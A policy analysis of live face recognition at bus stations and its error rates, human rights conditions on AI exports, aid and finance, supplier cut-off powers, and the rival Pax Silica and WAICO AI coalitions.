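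The average also doesn't show how errors are distributed between groups. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of travellers and has a false match rate of 0.3%, while the rate for everyone else is 0.05%. The minority then gets 120 of the 200 false alerts (0.3% of 40,000), and the majority gets 80 (0.05% of 160,000). If officers stop everyone the system flags, a fifth of the travellers will face 60% of the false stops. Minority commuters who pass the cameras 500 times a year would average 1.5 false alerts each, compared with one every four years for other commuters. In practice the errors would be less evenly spread, because someone who resembles a person on the list may be flagged repeatedly.

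A stricter threshold changes the balance. The table's figures depend on the gap between the two groups staying the same, which the donor would have to test. The last column shows the stricter setting on a day when only five wanted people pass through.

| Per day | Proposed threshold | Stricter threshold | Stricter threshold, five wanted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted people detected | 45 | 40 | 4 |
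| Wanted people missed | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| False alerts | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| False alerts for the minority | 120 | 12 | 12 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 18% | 67% | 17% |

The stricter threshold misses five more wanted people a day and spares 180 other people a false alert. That looks like a good trade-off unless the five are very dangerous. But the last column shows that even a strict system's alerts are usually wrong if few wanted people use the station. A supplier can't promise that a given share of alerts will be correct, because that share depends on who uses the station.

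### How realistic the numbers are

Suppliers like to quote results from tests on still photos, the easiest kind of test. In 2024 the best face recognition software missed 0.15% of the people it searched for, at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier, announced that it had come first in most of NIST's latest tests and had cut its errors on visa and border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

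Tests on video are a better guide, because people in a bus station don't pose for the camera. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) covers 31 algorithms from 11 developers. In footage of a concourse, the best algorithm missed 5% of the people it should have matched to a list of 48,000, while the best in 2015 had missed 35%. The invented detection rate of 90% is therefore realistic for a good product. But the concourse footage came from ten professional cameras and showed only 50 actors. On television footage, where people often turn away from the camera, the best algorithm missed 20%. A ministry with old cameras mounted near the ceiling should expect worse results than in the concourse.

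The false match rate of 0.1% is high by current standards. London's Metropolitan Police had a similar rate at Oxford Circus in 2020, when its system scanned 8,600 faces and produced eight alerts, seven of them false, according to The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week*. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces with a false alert rate of 0.0003%, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. At that rate, the bus stations would have about four false alerts a week.

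Watchlist size explains part of such differences, because every extra photo is another chance of a false match. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police had the National Physical Laboratory test their system. In 2023 the laboratory reported that the system detected 89% of the people on the watchlist. It wrongly matched about one passer-by in 6,000 when the watchlist had 10,000 photos, and about one in 60,000 when the watchlist had 1,000.

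The sixfold gap between groups is plausible too. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives false alarm rates for people born in different regions. One algorithm's rate for East Asian women was about 200 times its rate for Eastern European women, while another had no group with a rate more than three times that of Eastern European women. NIST warns that the figures depend on who is in the photo database, so they are useful for comparing products but can't predict the gap at a particular bus station.

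The London figures show how hard it is to judge such a gap from a few errors. Eight of the ten false alerts in the 2025 report involved Black people, and the police called the imbalance statistically insignificant. If 40% of the people scanned were Black and everyone faced the same risk of a false alert, the chance of eight or more of the ten involving Black people would be only about 1%. If half were Black, the chance would be about 5%. The police's claim is therefore convincing only if close to half the people scanned were Black. The donor should ask for a test with enough volunteers from each group, rather than wait for false alerts to accumulate.

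The number of wanted people, 50, is the least certain of the invented figures. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that London's cameras led to 962 arrests that year, or roughly one for every 3,000 faces. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and had 61 alerts, all correct by the force's own account. Both forces choose where to send their cameras. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations in 2026 and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). If wanted people had been as common there as in the invented case, about 80 of them would have walked past the cameras. Bus stations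 are much more like railway stations than like the streets London's police select, so the ministry needs evidence for its estimate.

### What accuracy cannot settle

Even a system that never made a mistake would scan 4,000 faces for every wanted person who passed. Whether that is lawful and necessary depends on the country's laws and on what other methods the police could use. In the EU, police may scan faces live in public places only for a few serious purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child, and they normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.

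Britain has no law specifically on live face recognition, and its use there is still disputed. A report by Zoë Garbett, a London politician, concluded that the police lacked clear legal authority, according to the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that the force defeated a court challenge to its use of the technology, and that its commissioner said the judgment confirmed it was acting lawfully. The ruling is of little use to a donor elsewhere because it depends on British law and the London police's published policies.

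The watchlist may matter more than the facial recognition software. Most of the people flagged in London were not wanted for arrest, according to Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners*. Police may have good reasons to look for others, such as missing people or offenders who must obey court orders. But in a country where the interior ministry can add names without anyone's approval, a watchlist could include journalists and strike leaders, and the software would identify them just as accurately.

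This is why some campaigners reject police face recognition whatever its error rate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considers it too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). The objection is strongest where courts are weak, because better software would help the police track opponents. A narrow use is easier to defend where judges and regulators can restrain the police in practice.

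Under **manage**, the donor has to give named people the power to act on these concerns. People can't complain about a false match they don't know about, so officers should tell anyone stopped because of a camera match why they were stopped and where to object. Someone outside the police must also be able to switch the system off. Castro warns that foreign customers dislike switches controlled by the supplier because they make customers dependent on it, so a local judge or data protection authority would be a better choice. The donor can keep its own influence by paying in stages, although that influence will shrink once the equipment is running.

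### The decision

The donor should refuse the scheme as proposed. The ministry hasn't shown that enough wanted people use the stations, the proposed threshold would produce four false alerts for every correct one, and nothing limits who goes on the list. If the country's police have a recent record of tracking opponents, the donor should refuse even a revised scheme, because it couldn't enforce promises about the list while operating from abroad.

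Otherwise the donor could pay for a three-month trial at two stations on these conditions:

- A published law allows the scanning and states its purpose, and an independent court or regulator has found it necessary.
- The watchlist contains only people whom a judge has ordered police to arrest for serious violent crimes, and an outside body inspects it every month.
- Before the trial, an independent laboratory tests the system at the stations with local volunteers. It must detect at least 80% of the people on a test list and wrongly match no more than 0.01% of others. No group's false match rate may be more than twice another's.
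- An officer compares the images and checks the person's identity before making an arrest.
- The system deletes the faces of people who don't match at once, and the police don't use the footage for anything else.
- A complaints office outside the police answers within 30 days and can order compensation.
- The data protection authority can switch off the cameras immediately. It must do so if the police add anyone to the list without a court order.
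- The ministry publishes the number of scans, alerts, stops and arrests every month, with false alerts broken down by group, and compares the arrests with those at two similar stations without cameras.

The limits of 80%, 0.01% and double the rate are examples, and another donor might reasonably set different ones. A donor should set its limits before the trial, when neither side knows the results. If the cameras find almost nobody, as in London's railway stations, the donor should stop paying even if there were no false alerts, because the scanning would have served no purpose.

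## Attaching human rights conditions to AI exports, finance and aid

A donor that pays for an AI system in stages can enforce its human rights conditions only while the recipient still wants the next payment. Governments that sell, finance or give away AI abroad have five main ways to enforce such conditions, and some remain effective much longer than others.

| Lever | A condition it can carry | Who checks | What happens on breach | Main weakness |
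|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | An independent test before launch | The donor's staff and auditors | The donor stops paying or asks for its money back | It ends when the money is spent |
| Public loans and guarantees | A rights assessment and a complaints office | The lender, often through consultants | The lender withholds an instalment or demands early repayment | The buyer can borrow elsewhere |
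| Export licence | Named users, permitted uses, regular reports | The licensing authority and the exporter | Fines, prosecution, refusal of later licences | Officials see little after delivery |
| Contract terms | A ban on mass surveillance, a right to audit | The supplier | Damages or termination | Enforcing the terms can cost the supplier a customer |
| Cutting off service | Access only for lawful use | The supplier, or a government that can give it orders | The service stops | It can hurt innocent users, and it can't reach software that the buyer runs alone |

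### Aid after USAID

In late September 2024, the State Department and USAID published the two documents Biden had requested, the AI in Global Development Playbook and the Global AI Research Agenda. The Playbook's executive summary, reproduced in ICTworks' *Introducing the United States AI in Global Development Playbook* (2024), has eight recommendations, based on consultations with hundreds of officials, companies and civil society groups. Most concern what poorer countries need to use AI at all, such as skills, electricity, computing power and data in local languages.

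Only the sixth recommendation is mainly about rights. It cites the risks of unlawful surveillance and political manipulation and calls for governance that protects privacy and fair access to services. Its heading refers to "rights-respecting" AI, the milder of the two phrases in Biden's order. The summary sets no test that a project must pass and names no use of AI that donors should refuse to fund. The fifth recommendation, which calls for rigorous testing of AI in development settings and publication of the findings, is more useful for drafting conditions because a donor can easily make it a term of a grant.

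AIhub's *US Global AI Research Agenda report released* (2024) lists the Research Agenda's five themes: how AI and societies affect each other, shared research infrastructure, AI for global problems, basic research including safety, and effects on jobs worldwide. *Prioritizing Workers in the US Global AI Research Agenda*, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, reported that the two documents included many of the group's proposals about the people who label training data. The Partnership wanted research on how suppliers employ these workers and whether poor conditions make the data less reliable. Buyers would need that evidence to set minimum conditions for data labellers.

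Neither the Playbook nor the Research Agenda had time to change much. Trump froze foreign aid on the day he revoked Biden's order. In March 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the administration had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes, and on 1 July the State Department took over the rest. There seems to be no public sign that the department has updated either document or makes grants depend on them, though other donors can still use them.

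The Leahy laws, an older American condition on aid, bar the United States from assisting a unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit has committed gross violations of human rights, such as torture. State Department staff check units before they receive help, and a unit that fails gets none until its government takes steps to bring those responsible to justice. The laws would stop a gift of face recognition software to an abusive police unit but not a commercial sale of the same software, so a shift from aid to exports weakens the condition.

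### The American AI Exports Program

Trump made AI exports the priority on 23 July 2025 with the *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme to promote full-stack AI packages. The rollout was delayed and sometimes confused, according to *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (Axios, 2026), and companies could not apply until April 2026.

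The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a group of companies led by an American firm to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data pipelines, models, cybersecurity, and applications. American content should normally make up at least 51% of the hardware's value, and Americans should own at least 51% of the company behind the model. A foreign "national champion" may supply the hardware or the model in exceptional cases, but only for its home country. No member or subcontractor may come from China or another "country of concern".

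The Secretary of Commerce consults other departments and then selects the AI export packages judged to serve the national interest. There is no scoring formula and no limit on how many packages can be selected. American officials then present the selected packages to foreign buyers. They may also speed up the packages' licence reviews and refer them for public finance, but selection doesn't guarantee a licence or a loan.

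Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times the department's internal estimate, IANS reported in *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But former Commerce officials had expected far more, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by GPPi, a Berlin think tank. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the department named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. The department now calls the programme the American SI Exports Program, after the government's new term "super intelligence". Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering all five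 layers. No sale seems to have been publicly credited to the programme yet.

Neither Trump's order nor the call for proposals contains the words "human rights". The closest provisions require applicants to describe their privacy and security measures and to identify end users who might raise export control problems. But the privacy measures are meant to secure the software, and officials consider end users when assessing national security. The order's examples of applications included education, healthcare and agriculture. The call for proposals added defence, law and government administration, where a faulty or abusive system can do more harm.

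The Secretary could still reject a package built for tracking dissidents, because "national interest" is broad enough to allow it. But nothing requires him to ask about such uses, and a rejected applicant would have no published standard to meet. The order also directs the State Department to analyse foreign regulations that make American products less competitive, which could include a partner country's privacy law.

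### The case for the programme and the case against

The administration argued in its order that American technology, standards and governance models should spread worldwide to strengthen alliances and secure the country's "technological dominance". Fogel called the contest with China "a race America has to win". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, predicts in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* that the country with the largest ecosystem of users and developers will win.

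There is also a human rights argument for American AI exports, which the administration has not emphasised. A country that doesn't buy from American suppliers may buy from Chinese ones, and American suppliers at least have to answer to American courts, journalists and shareholders. This is a reason to prefer American suppliers only if someone applies that pressure, and the programme's rules don't ensure that anyone will.

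*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026), by Sam Winter-Levy and Teddy Tawil, argues that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft, not to approve deals that companies would make anyway. GPPi similarly worries that officials could claim credit for deals they did nothing to bring about, since companies' own sales channels seem to work well. IFP, an American think tank, is more hopeful because the government has diplomatic, regulatory and economic tools that companies lack.

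Their dispute matters to whether conditions would work. If Salesforce or Microsoft can make a sale without official help, threatening to withdraw that help won't change how they make it. Conditions would have more effect on sales that need public money or a licence, such as a large data centre in a country that banks consider risky.

### Public loans and guarantees

The programme's financing could subject it to human rights standards that its own rules omit. Trump's order directs agencies to support selected packages with loans, guarantees, equity and political risk insurance, but each agency must still follow the laws that govern it.

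The 2018 law that founded the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in poorer countries, is more useful. It requires the corporation to have an independent office that reports on compliance with standards, including those on human rights, and hears complaints about projects. A family evicted to make way for a data centre the corporation financed could complain to this office. The corporation can refuse further payments if the borrower breaks its loan agreement, but it has less influence once it has paid out the whole loan.

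The Export-Import Bank lends to foreign buyers of American goods. Its charter lets it reject an application for reasons such as human rights only if the president determines that doing so would serve the national interest. A government that wants the bank to screen AI exports for abuse would therefore need the president to make that determination.

### Export licences and what they can demand

Recent chip deals show that the American government can set strict conditions when it cares about them. Under a deal with Qatar, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 23 November 2026). A Qatari state company may receive 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres run by American firms. The deal sets rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the Bureau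 of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce's export control agency, will monitor compliance continuously. The announcement does not mention any human rights conditions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule published four days earlier, regulates more of what happens after delivery. Foreign data centres must investigate who owns their customers, and they need a licence if they begin to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Countries that tolerate evasion risk import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American-owned companies that file reports. GPPi expects the exports programme to focus on markets like Brazil and Indonesia, so Commerce was promoting and restricting AI sales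 there in the same week.

These controls are meant to keep computing power from China's military and intelligence services. But a data centre operator that can identify who owns its customers can also check whether one of them is a secret police force. Governments could require this check using the same kind of control, though it would take a political decision and some extra staff.

### Controls on surveillance technology

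The United States has used export controls in response to human rights abuses before. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese police bodies and companies, including the camera maker Hikvision and the face recognition firm SenseTime, on its Entity List because of their part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Suppliers need a licence to send American technology to a listed organisation, and usually don't get one. A listing can make a company's products worse or more expensive, but it doesn't stop the company from selling them to other countries.

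Biden tried to make human rights controls on exports international. In December 2021 the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, and in March 2023 about two dozen governments endorsed its code of conduct. They promised to consider human rights when they license technology that could be used for serious abuses, and to share information about the risks. China is not a member of the initiative, and the code is voluntary, with no one assigned to check whether governments follow it.

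The European Union's rules are binding. Exporters need a licence for listed products such as spyware and phone-interception equipment. Since September 2021, national authorities can also require a licence for unlisted surveillance products by informing the exporter that the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own due diligence must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Each member state sets its own penalties. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without the licence required under the pre-2021 rules, after the group had gone into insolvency.

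The rule on unlisted products covers only those "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". The European Commission said in 2024 guidance that face recognition could qualify in some circumstances, but not automatically. A manufacturer of visible cameras at a bus station could argue that they are not covert, even though a camera in plain view can still lead to a protester's arrest.

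To address the same gap, the US Commerce Department proposed in July 2024 to require export licences for face recognition systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but it had not finalised the rule when Biden left office.

### Who sells surveillance AI, and to whom

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman collected data on 1,636 deals in which companies from 36 countries sold AI to 136 other countries between 2008 and 2021. They identified the face recognition deals and compared the buyers' political systems. They then made the same comparison for American AI exports and for China's exports of other advanced technologies.

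China was the largest exporter of face recognition, with 201 deals compared with 128 for the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China. The researchers found no such tendency among buyers of American AI or of China's other advanced exports, which suggests that closer trade ties with China don't fully explain the pattern. These governments were also especially likely to buy in years of domestic unrest, and their institutions tended to weaken around the time of the purchase.

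The study can't show that the cameras caused the decline, because a government that is becoming more repressive may both buy cameras and weaken its courts. It counts a small pilot the same as a national network, and it misses secret purchases. The researchers had better evidence from within China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), they matched nearly three million government contracts with 9,267 incidents of unrest. Local authorities bought more face recognition after unrest, and later protests were smaller than otherwise expected. To allow for other causes, the researchers looked at weather, since good weather brings people onto the streets. Where police had bought more of the technology, good weather led to less protest than it had before.

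China is the leading supplier of AI surveillance, but other suppliers can also do harm. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found that American companies supplied it in 32 countries and that about half of advanced democracies used such systems.

The most practical finding for licensing officers is that an interior ministry that asks for face recognition a few months after large protests deserves much closer scrutiny than one that has planned the purchase for years. The figures also show the limits of acting alone, because when Washington refuses a licence, the ministry can often find a Chinese supplier. A refusal still keeps the exporter from taking part in the abuse, and it may leave the ministry with a more expensive or weaker system.

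### Cutting off service

Cloud services allow a supplier to act after a sale, since the customer's system keeps running on the supplier's computers. In the best-known case, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call jointly reported in August 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud in Europe. Seven weeks later Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services the unit used. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, which its terms of service forbid.

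Microsoft had not discovered the problem itself. That May it had announced that a review found no evidence that its products had been used to harm people in Gaza. Because it had promised customers not to read their data, its investigators relied on business records such as invoices and emails. A contractual ban is of limited use if the supplier can't see a breach, so a government that wants such a ban should also ask for audit rights and a channel for whistleblowers.

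Microsoft's decision was narrow. The Israeli military kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity, which spared people who had nothing to do with the recordings. The decision also came late. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The decision gave the people whose calls the unit had recorded no compensation and no assurance that the recordings had been deleted.

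### The "kill switch" dispute

Buyers who have done nothing wrong may also worry that a supplier could cut them off. In a cable dated 16 July 2026, Marco Rubio gave American diplomats around the world talking points for rebutting claims that the United States had a "kill switch" in its technology. Reuters saw the cable, and its report appears in The Jerusalem Post as *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*.

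On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government did not publish the order, and most of what is known about it comes from the company, though an American official confirmed who had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and the company turned the models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

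Anthropic said the government was worried about ways of bypassing the models' safeguards. The company considered these bypasses minor and common to other models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that the order most likely rested on a 2018 law. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used this power to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but they had never used it so broadly.

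The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). This was hardly reassuring for foreign customers, since it suggested that access depended on American interests as well as safety.

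In the cable, Rubio argued that "pausing narrow uses" or asking for 30 days of testing before release is not a kill switch, and that the government has no "magic button". He didn't mention Anthropic or the June order, but Reuters linked the cable to the backlash against the order, and the 30 days match Trump's testing scheme. Rubio was right that no evidence has emerged of a hidden device for turning off foreign systems. But the June order was not narrow, and it applied to models that customers were already using. The government could stop the service with a letter because an American company controlled it, and the effect on a foreign user, such as a hospital in Berlin, would have been the same as that of a kill switch.

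European politicians drew this conclusion. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said the episode proved that the United States "holds a real 'kill-switch' over essential technologies". Asian technology executives used the episode to advertise their own products. Rubio responded by telling diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rivals from scratch as a waste of money.

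### Control that a buyer can accept

Microsoft could stop serving Unit 8200, and Anthropic could stop serving the world, because each ran the service it supplied. An exporter that keeps the power to stop abuse can't promise never to interrupt a customer's service. Buyers also have reason to fear that this power will be used for other purposes. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court later chose a German alternative to Microsoft's office software. GPPi warns that the US government could also offer restricted technology only to countries that buy the rest of their AI from American companies.

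Technical designs can reduce a buyer's dependence on a foreign supplier, but they can also make misuse harder to detect or stop. A government can run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no foreign supplier can turn it off or stop its misuse. Confidential computing is a compromise in which special hardware keeps data encrypted even while a cloud provider's machines process it, but the provider can still end the service. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, suggests using the exports programme to help pay the extra cost for sensitive work in health, finance and defence. Confidential computing would reassure a health ministry that a foreign company can't read its patients' records, but it would also have made it harder for Microsoft to find out what an intelligence unit was storing.

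Legal limits on the power to cut off service are cheaper. The contract can list the abuses that justify a cut-off, such as mass surveillance of civilians, and rule out trade disputes as grounds. It can require evidence, have an independent arbitrator decide within days, and restrict the cut-off to the office responsible. Other users would get notice and time to move their data. The exporter's government would also have to accept these limits, because a contract between a company and its customer can't override a government order like the one Anthropic received.

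How much power an exporter should keep to shut off a system depends on what the system does. If a hospital's diagnostic software stops working, patients may die, so the buyer should have a local copy or a second supplier, and the exporter should give up any power to cut it off without warning. If a police force's face recognition stops working, officers can return to ordinary methods while a judge looks at the evidence. The exporter should therefore insist on a quick way to suspend that system, and treat a ministry's refusal to accept one as a reason not to sell.

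## Deciding whether to join rival AI coalitions

Governments that depend on foreign AI can now join either of two coalitions. The United States leads Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, critical minerals and other things AI needs. China leads the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it launched in July 2026 to promote cooperation on AI, especially with developing countries. Both coalitions offer help to countries that can't build advanced AI alone. American officials have considered telling partners that they can't belong to both.

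### Pax Silica

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed Pax Silica's founding declaration, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs attached to its *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The declaration is short and non-binding. The signatories encourage joint work on areas from minerals and energy to data centres and frontier models. They also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", counter dumping and protect sensitive technology.

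They didn't name China or describe a race. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, was blunter at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, in January 2026. He wanted "American-led systems" to become "the global default" and accused America's opponents of using other countries' dependence to control them.

Reports disagree about how many members Pax Silica has. Fourteen countries had signed before the June 2026 summit, and the State Department then named ten more, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Italy signed at the end of July. That makes 25 countries, the figure in ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), or 26 signatories including the European Union. Higher counts include partners that haven't signed; Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, for example, adds Taiwan.

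A larger group of 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement in June. They support "pro-growth" regulation, plan joint research and agree to explore exporting AI systems together (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*). The signatories are easily confused with the members of Pax Silica. *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) announced that Estonia had become an observer in Pax Silica and signed Pax Silica's "Declaration on Artificial Intelligence", which appears to mean the AI Opportunity Statement.

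On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is about protecting AI technology and infrastructure. They were the United States, its newer partners India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and six of the original seven signatories.

The signatories proposed five working groups on innovation policy, advanced AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes, but the working groups could prepare some.

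It is unclear how much money members will receive. In March the State Department announced plans to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department offered up to $50 million for a system to check and speed up shipments of AI goods, starting in Panama's ports, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Applicants had eight days to respond, and by mid-November Bureaucracy Times had been unable to confirm a winner.

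### China's action plan and WAICO

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after Trump released his. The Chinese plan has 13 points and creates no legal duties. On safety, it supports risk testing, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies, and it proposes platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments. It also offers developing countries help with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training.

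Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organisation, WAICO, at the same conference. A year later, on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create it, with headquarters in Shanghai. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela and ten African countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some prestige, although it is independent of the UN.

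By November, China had ratified the agreement and counted 38 founding members, according to *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post about a Foreign Ministry briefing. The ministry's spokesperson said China was taking the lead in ratifying and would now work to get WAICO running, so it probably has little staff or activity yet.

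Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that the agreement commits WAICO to making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". The Chinese state news agency did not explain how members will vote, what they will pay, or whether companies and civil society groups can take part. A government should find out before ratifying, because the answers will determine whether members can outvote the host.

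China says WAICO will focus on practical cooperation and on building skills in the global South. In 2024, China promised to run ten AI courses and seminars for developing countries by the end of 2025. Xi Jinping also promotes China's open-weight models as an alternative to American technology. Milev (2026) argues in *The real purpose of Waico, China’s AI club* that the organisation can shape how countries use AI without any formal authority. Training could be one way to do this, because officials who learn to test AI on Chinese models in Shanghai may later write the same tests into their own countries' rules.

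| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Secure AI supply chains and expand trade among trusted partners | Promote cooperation on AI and its governance, especially in the global South |
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | A treaty, awaiting ratification by most signatories |
| What members get | Joint investment projects, and a promise to "endeavor" to give them access to AI technology | Training and practical cooperation; anyone can already download China's open-weight models |
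| What they give up | Nothing in law, but they face pressure to match US controls and perhaps to stay out of WAICO | Whatever the treaty requires, and possibly some American goodwill |
| Safety | "Trustworthy" AI, with no promise to test models or report incidents | "Safe" AI; China's 2025 plan supports testing, but WAICO has announced no testing programme |
| Human rights | No mention; the AI Opportunity Statement refers to the rule of law | A "people-centered approach" and support for the purposes of the UN Charter |

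Neither coalition gives a citizen much protection against an abusive AI system. A WAICO member could cite the UN Charter, whose purposes include promoting respect for human rights. But the Charter also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters, and Chinese diplomats often use that principle to reject criticism of a government's human rights record. Members of Pax Silica have even less wording to cite, although many of them have stronger human rights laws at home.

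### Kazakhstan and the letter

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in late June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. American officials had celebrated Kazakhstan as Pax Silica's first member in Central Asia and a source of critical minerals. At WAICO's launch, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said the organisation could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

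Kazakhstan has good reasons to stay close to both the United States and China. It borders China and Russia, sells oil and minerals to many countries, and has long tried to avoid depending on any one of them. Joining both coalitions also committed it to little at first, since Pax Silica is non-binding and it had signed but not ratified the WAICO treaty.

In August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft urged governments to "choose deliberately" and said that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside" membership of competing initiatives. An American official told Reuters that "you can't have it both ways". Reuters did not know when the department would send the letter or whether it would change the text first. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) reproduces the Reuters report.

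The letter's legal basis is weak. The Pax Silica declaration has no exclusivity clause, and some of the intended recipients, such as Estonia, had never signed it. But the US government doesn't need a legal basis to exclude countries from projects it funds. A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington objected to politicising trade and technology.

There seems to be no public evidence that the State Department sent the letter or that Pax Silica removed Kazakhstan. Ten members signed in San Francisco. Kazakhstan did not, but neither did Germany, Norway and more than a dozen others, so this doesn't prove that Washington was punishing Kazakhstan. Still, working in a smaller group may be an easy way to exclude a member without expelling it.

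### Joining one coalition

A country that joins only one of the rival coalitions avoids the risk of being caught between the two, and it may get more from a patron that trusts it. The EU hopes that Pax Silica will strengthen chip supplies and create business opportunities, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). A poor country that sees little chance of American investment could reasonably choose WAICO for the training it offers.

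The Philippines chose Pax Silica in April 2026 and was offered an industrial hub of about 1,600 hectares north of Manila. In May the head of the Philippine agency that manages the site said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied asking for immunity. Farmers' groups fear losing land, and others object to the amount of water and electricity the hub would use. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people were protesting by the time of the San Francisco signing. The government may still get factories and jobs, but the deal has already hurt it politically.

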